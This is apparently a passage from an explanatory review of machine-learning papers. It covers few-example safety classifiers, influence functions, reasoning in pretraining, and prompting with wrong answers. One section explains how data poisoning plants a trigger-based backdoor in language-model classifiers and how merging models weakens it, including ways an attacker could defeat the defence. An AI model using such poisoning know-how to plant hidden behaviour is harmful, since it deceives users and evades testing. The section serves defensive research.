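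The table shows the ten tasks that had an earlier result to compare against, from a BERT model trained on a full training set (24,000 examples for each dialogue task). The third column gives PaLM 62B's best result when the prompt simply included 6 or 12 examples. Scores are F1 for dialogue and AUC for comments, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Earlier best | Examples in the prompt | Prompt tuning, 80 examples | Prompt tuning, 2,000 examples |
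|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: standard | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Dialogue: written to fool a classifier | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Dialogue: several turns | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Comments: antagonistic | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Comments: condescending | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Comments: dismissive | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Comments: generalising | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
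| Comments: hostile | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Comments: sarcastic | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Comments: unhealthy overall | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The paper's main claim is that tuning a model on as few as 80 examples can achieve state-of-the-art performance. In its reported results, the model tuned on 80 examples beat the earlier best on five tasks, tied on one and fell short on four. With 2,000 examples, it beat the earlier best on all ten, still using far less data than the BERT models needed for dialogue.

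The figure of 80 also excludes some of the labelled examples the team used. In the dialogue and comment experiments, they tested P on 500 further labelled examples after each pass through the training set and kept the best version. A forum with only 80 labelled posts could not do this. The method also depends on a large model. T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, scored 0.18 on the standard dialogue task with 80 examples, though it reached 0.90 with 2,000.

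A dataset that one person can write in a day will contain that person's biases, as Mozes and colleagues acknowledge, but it is small enough for others to read and correct. In a companion paper, Mozes studied how to trace a tuned classifier's errors to individual training examples. Users who reword their posts may remain a problem, since the misuse survey cites experiments in which adversarial examples fooled models adapted by prefix tuning, a method closely related to prompt tuning.

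For future work, Mozes and colleagues suggested starting from models that already follow instructions and using an LLM to produce some of the training data. A current chat model can apply the written policy without tuning if the policy is included in its prompt. A forum would then need labelled examples mainly to check that the model applies the rules as the moderators do.

### Merging models to weaken a backdoor

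A filter may not help if someone has tampered with the model it relies on. Data poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. In an example from the misuse survey, an attacker adds texts that mention James Bond to the training data and labels them all as negative. The trained model then classifies any text with that name as negative and handles other texts normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to expose the backdoor.

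Many defences require the training data or knowledge of the attack, and people who download a model from a public collection such as Hugging Face often have neither. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed merging the suspect model with other models that do the same task. The paper lists Mozes under both UCL and Cohere, so he already had a position at the company in 2024.

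The simplest way to merge models is to average each parameter across them. If W₁ to Wₙ are the weights of n models, the merged model has the weights

W′ = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) / n.

Averaging the weights of n models preserves their ability to do the task because all of them have learned it. Only one has learned to react to a given trigger, so averaging shrinks the weight changes behind that reaction to roughly 1/n of their original size. This explanation is approximate, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights. Arora and colleagues similarly attribute the effect to the backdoor becoming a minority pattern, and say that the method still needs a theoretical analysis.

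They tested the method mainly on BERT classifiers with five kinds of backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of texts containing the trigger that the model gives the attacker's chosen label. For a backdoor triggered by rare words, the rate on film review sentences was 100%. Merging the model with one clean model reduced it to 59.3%, and adding four more models with different backdoors reduced it to 12.7%. Merging the five backdoored models without the clean one reduced it to 17.3%. A user therefore doesn't need to know which models are safe, as long as any backdoors in them differ.

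Across all five attacks and four datasets, the average success rate fell from 95.4% to 25.7%, a 73% reduction and close to the "about 75%" in the abstract. A clean model gave the attacker's label 19.6% of the time through ordinary mistakes, so the remaining 25.7% overstates the attacks' remaining effect. Accuracy on normal texts hardly changed. The remaining success rate ranged from 2.8% on news articles to 50.5% on offensive language, where the clean model already gave the attacker's label 42.4% of the time.

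Arora and colleagues also claim in the abstract that merging consistently outperforms other recent defences. This is too strong, since DAN, a method that filters out suspicious inputs, averaged 19.8%. But DAN needs some clean examples, and in their tests it also needed the exact number of poisoned inputs, which a defender would rarely know.

According to the misuse survey, most research on backdoor defences had used models of about BERT's size. Arora and colleagues also tried Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters and obtained similar results on film review sentences and on a question-answering dataset. However, all the models in a merge must have the same architecture and do the same task, so suitable models can be hard to find.

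The defence also depends on which models are merged. Merging the backdoored film review model with a single clean model trained on IMDb left the rare-word attack's success rate at 99.5%. Adding models trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews reduced it to 13.1%. When a backdoored model had been trained for three times as long as the clean model it was merged with, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time. An attacker could also upload several models with the same backdoor. If a user merged those, averaging would probably preserve the trigger because it would no longer be a minority pattern.

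## What language models draw on when they reason

A language model that solves a mathematics problem may be repeating an answer from its training data or applying a method it learned from many examples, and only the method would help with a new problem. Researchers would normally check by keeping test questions out of the training data, but LLMs learn from so much text that nobody can rule out that the text contains a test question or a reworded version of one. Another approach is to start from an output and look for the training examples that made it more likely. Mozes worked on this approach first for small classifiers at Google and then for pretraining data at Cohere.

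### Tracing a classifier's errors to its training data

*Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023), which came out of Mozes's Google internship, looks for the wrong labels behind safety classifiers' errors. The classifiers use prompt tuning, which needs few labelled examples, so each wrong label does more damage.

The paper's method, G-BAIR, builds on an earlier technique called TracIn, which compares gradients. A gradient has one number for each trainable parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. For a training example z and a misclassified example z′, the influence score is

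I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′) · ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training on z moves the parameters against its gradient. A positive score therefore means that training on z increases the loss on z′, so z may have helped to cause the error. The team also scaled the gradients to equal length, so that a few examples with very large ones would not dominate.

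Storing a full gradient for every example would be impractical for a model with 62 billion parameters. With prompt tuning, the team needed only 8,192 numbers per example. In one case, a classifier flagged the harmless remark "that sounds fun my girlfriend loves to hunt" as offensive. The most influential training example was "that sounds like bad coffee", labeled "not OK".

G-BAIR uses these scores to repair the training set:

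1. Train the prompt vectors on the labelled examples, 1,000 in the experiments.
2. Classify 500 validation examples with trusted labels and keep the ones the classifier gets wrong.
3. For each error, find the three most influential training examples.
4. Flip the labels of the 20 training examples that come up most often.
5. Retrain the vectors and repeat, for ten rounds in total.

To test this, the team flipped 30% of the training labels at random. On ordinary dialogue, this cut T5 XXL's average precision (maximum 1) from 0.97 to 0.45, and G-BAIR raised it to 0.76. Choosing examples by similarity of meaning instead of by gradients gave 0.39, about the same as choosing at random. The average precision of the larger PaLM 62B fell only from 0.98 to 0.87. G-BAIR raised it to 0.93, but choosing by meaning did almost as well, at 0.92.

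These are the best scores from the ten rounds, and a user would need more trusted data to know when to stop. The need for trusted labels is the main limitation. G-BAIR worked about as well with 300 validation examples as with 3,000, but someone with 300 trusted examples could also train on them directly, which the paper does not test. Random flips are easier to correct than real disagreements about what is offensive, which may need a human decision, according to the paper.

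### How an influence function works

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied a similar idea to the pretraining of whole LLMs in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). Laura Ruis of UCL led the study while working at Cohere, and it appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one document were given more or less weight in training.

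The exact way to find out would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare the results. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. An influence function instead gives a document x a tiny extra weight in training and calculates how far the trained parameters θ* would shift. Combining that shift with the output's sensitivity to each parameter gives

I(x) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*).

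- ∇f(θ*) is the output gradient. Here f is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer, including any written steps, and the gradient shows how f would change with each parameter. The ᵀ turns this list on its side so that it can be multiplied by the rest.
- ∇L(x, θ*) is the document gradient, which shows how the model's loss on x would change with each parameter. Training reduces the loss by moving against this gradient, which explains the minus sign.
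- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total training loss curves. Its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the shift small where the rest of the training data holds the parameters firmly in place, and larger where it does not.

If a model has a single parameter, with an output gradient of 2, a document gradient of −3 and a curvature of 6, the influence is −2 × 1/6 × (−3) = 1. The score is positive, so the document makes the answer more likely. If the curvature, which TracIn leaves out, were 60 instead, the influence would be only 0.1.

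The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 49 billion billion entries, too many to compute or store. Ruis and her co-authors therefore used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Grosse and colleagues had adapted to LLMs in 2023. It treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices. It covers only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and omits the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. Even so, the team had to estimate about 70 billion numbers for the 7B model and 320 billion for the 35B model.

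To check whether the estimates identified data that affects accuracy, the team fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, then repeated the fine-tuning without the 2,000 that influence functions ranked highest. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 43% after removing TracIn's top 2,000 and 57% after removing 2,000 at random. The estimates found data that affected accuracy, but the test covered only fine-tuning data, as repeating it on pretraining data would have been far too expensive.

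### Searching five million documents

The main study compared two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ranking all the pretraining documents for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so Ruis and colleagues sampled 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, from throughout the training run.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. Half of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The rest were two-step sums for the 7B model and linear equations for the 35B model. The team chose tasks that each model got right at least 80% of the time. It then ranked the documents by their influence on each answer and searched the top 500 for the answer.

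| Result | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The rules for what counted as an answer were generous. For (7 − 4) × 7, one document could contain 7 − 4 = 3 and another 3 × 7 = 21. The calculation could be written in words or form part of a longer one, but the numbers had to match, so 8 − 4 = 4 did not count. The team searched with keywords and with Command R+, a larger Cohere model, and checked the hits by hand. The 7.4% comes from only two arithmetic questions, which would be 5% of all 40.

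A low figure is weak evidence if the sample contains no answers to find. The team searched part of the wider sample and found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500. One question had a complete answer, split between two documents that ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st. This supports the claim that the 7B model wasn't retrieving these answers. But for the 35B model, the team found no complete answer to a reasoning question anywhere it looked, so the 0% is much weaker evidence.

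The highly ranked documents often explained or demonstrated a method. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that divides the difference between two points' y-coordinates by the difference between their x-coordinates. The model can apply this method to the points (93, 28) and (74, 47) and get −1, although neither point appears in the function. Knowing such a method is procedural knowledge, the knowledge of how to carry out a kind of task.

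Some documents contain both an answer and a method. The second-ranked document for (5 − 3) × 12 is a worksheet on the order of operations that also includes 5 − 3 = 2. It ranks in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so its influence probably comes mostly from showing how to do such sums. By comparison, a list of trivia that gives the height of Mount Everest ranks in the top ten for 4 of 40 factual questions.

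The same pattern appears across the whole sample. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one reasoning question strongly predicted its influence on others of the same type. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation. With five million scores per question, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant, so the paper's very small p-values are little indication of how strong the correlations are.

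A better test uses control questions that look like reasoning questions but require no reasoning, such as one that states a line's slope and then asks for it. Influence mostly did not correlate across these questions, so similar wording cannot explain the whole effect. The team did find that the formatting of the written steps explained some of it.

Individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models generalise from a broad set of documents when they reason. For the 35B model, however, the highest-ranked documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, which the researchers say may be noise.

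Code was much more common among the influential documents than in the pretraining data. Documents from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, many about programming, appeared near the top of the reasoning rankings about ten times as often as expected by chance, and other code appeared about twice as often. This fits the common belief that code helps models reason, but it does not show that code teaches reasoning in particular, because code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers *less* likely and in the rankings for the control questions.

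### How far the evidence rules out retrieval

The team searched only a small part of the pretraining data, a quarter of one percent if the full data came to a trillion tokens. The models might therefore depend on rare documents that the sample missed, in which case the answers could still rank highly in a search of the full data.

Ruis and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely for three reasons. First, the top documents are clearly relevant to the questions, while many answers to individual steps are in the sample but do not rank highly. Second, influence correlates strongly across questions of the same type. Third, the control questions look similar but do not show the same results. They add that a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

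That last point is convincing, but it suggests a different form of memorisation. A model could have learned 7 − 4 = 3 from thousands of documents that each contributed too little to rank highly. The correlations only partly rule this out, because one worksheet can contain dozens of different sums. The slope questions are better evidence, since memorised sums would not explain why a formula without the right numbers ranks so highly. A model may well remember the small sums and use a learned method to put them in order.

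The study also left out the effects of fine-tuning. The answers came from models that Cohere had trained to follow instructions, and that training may have taught them to write out their steps. Ruis and colleagues cite research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. That is harder to assume for later models such as Command A, which also learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that models can, in principle, reason by combining methods from related documents, although they may still retrieve answers that appear often enough in their training data.

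A more direct test is to change the training data and observe the effect. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues did this in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), building on a 2025 study in which Hu and colleagues trained models on formal languages before ordinary text. Jiang and colleagues use "procedural" differently, to describe the output of simple algorithms, such as sorted lists or sequences of balanced brackets, which contains no explanation of how to do anything.

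Training on a small amount of such data before normal pretraining, 0.1% to 0.3% of the total, improved models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They reached the same loss with only 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics data. In tests on small models, shuffling the sequences removed the benefit, so the structure of the data must matter.

Jiang and colleagues show that a model can learn something useful for language and mathematics from data that contains no facts about either. They do not show that worked solutions teach reasoning. Showing that would require adding such documents to the training data or removing them. But their results point to a gap in the Cohere study, whose influence estimates left out the attention layers. On most of Jiang and colleagues' algorithmic tasks, the useful structure was in those layers.

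LLMs can now solve problems far harder than two-step sums, but how they do it remains an open question. The pattern Ruis and colleagues found in simple arithmetic may not hold for a long proof.

### Learning from wrong answers

A prompt can also teach a model a method. In *No Need for Explanations*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) asked what a model gains from seeing mistakes made by people or other models. Earlier researchers had assumed that wrong answers help only if someone explains the errors.

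One of the paper's examples concerns a box with four bags of 20 cookies, each cookie containing 20 calories. The correct answer is 1,600 calories. The wrong answer calculates 400 calories per bag and then divides by four instead of multiplying. The team compared three kinds of prompt, each with eight worked examples:

- The chain-of-thought prompt gave each question with a correct step-by-step answer.
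- The explicit prompt added a wrong answer and an explanation of the error.
- The implicit prompt added the wrong answer without the explanation.

Older, weaker models supplied the wrong answers, while GPT-4 wrote the explanations, which the team checked. The team tested seven models on four mathematics datasets, which covered school arithmetic (GSM8K and ASDiv), algebra from postgraduate admissions tests (AQuA) and competition problems (PRM800K). The models had to solve new questions, correct wrong answers and judge whether an answer was right. On PRM800K, they also had to judge single steps. The table shows the percentage of new GSM8K questions that each model solved.

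| Model | Chain of thought | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.8 | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Command R | 63.1 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Command R+ | 69.7 | 76.0 | 79.9 |
| Command R Refresh | 78.9 | 75.9 | 79.2 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 75.6 | 82.0 | 86.3 |
| Titan Text G1 Express | 29.7 | 33.2 | 34.7 |
| WizardLM | 91.3 | 91.5 | 91.5 |

Across all models, datasets and tasks, the implicit prompt beat the explicit one in 88% of cases and the chain-of-thought prompt in 85%. The gains were often small. On new questions, the implicit prompt averaged 1.9 percentage points higher than the explicit prompt and 1.6 higher than chain of thought. Command R, the smallest model of known size, solved fewer questions with the implicit prompt than with chain of thought on three of the four datasets.

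The gains were larger for correcting wrong answers, at 2.2 points over the explicit prompt and 4.4 over chain of thought. For judging whole answers, the average F1 score rose by 5.6 points over chain of thought, but half of that rise came from two results, those for Command R and Command R+ on PRM800K.

The implicit prompt is longer than the chain-of-thought prompt, and the extra length alone might have helped, so the team added six more correct examples to the chain-of-thought prompt to make the lengths about equal. On average, the implicit prompt still did better on every dataset and task except judging AQuA answers, where the two tied. Including wrong answers therefore seems to help more than adding correct examples.

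Alazraki and colleagues, who presented the work at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, suggest that explanations constrain the model too much. When models had to explain errors themselves, those given the explicit prompt wrote explanations that were closer to the prompt's examples, with an average similarity of 0.152, compared with 0.093 for the implicit prompt. These explanations were also over 50% longer. Human raters still judged the two sets almost equally good, at 1.01 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 2, while explanations from the chain-of-thought prompt scored 0.68.

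So the models could work out what was wrong without examples of explanations. It is less certain whether imitation also caused the lower scores. Models usually copy the style of their examples, and here the copied explanations were no worse. A direct test would vary the style of the explanations but not their content.

Another possible cause is the distance between related parts of the prompt. *The Curse of CoT* reports that 16 models did worse at inferring patterns from examples with chain-of-thought prompting than when they answered directly. It attributes this partly to the reasoning text, which adds distance between the parts of the prompt that the model has to connect. In the explicit prompt, the explanation likewise separates the wrong answer from the correct one, which might make them harder to compare.

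The benefit of showing mistakes may also depend on the task. In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and Von Der Wense (2025) report negative results for a method that puts corrections into the prompt, and no benefit from choosing harder examples. Alazraki and colleagues tested only mathematics, where an answer is usually clearly right or wrong. They leave other subjects, and training on wrong answers instead of prompting with them, to future work.
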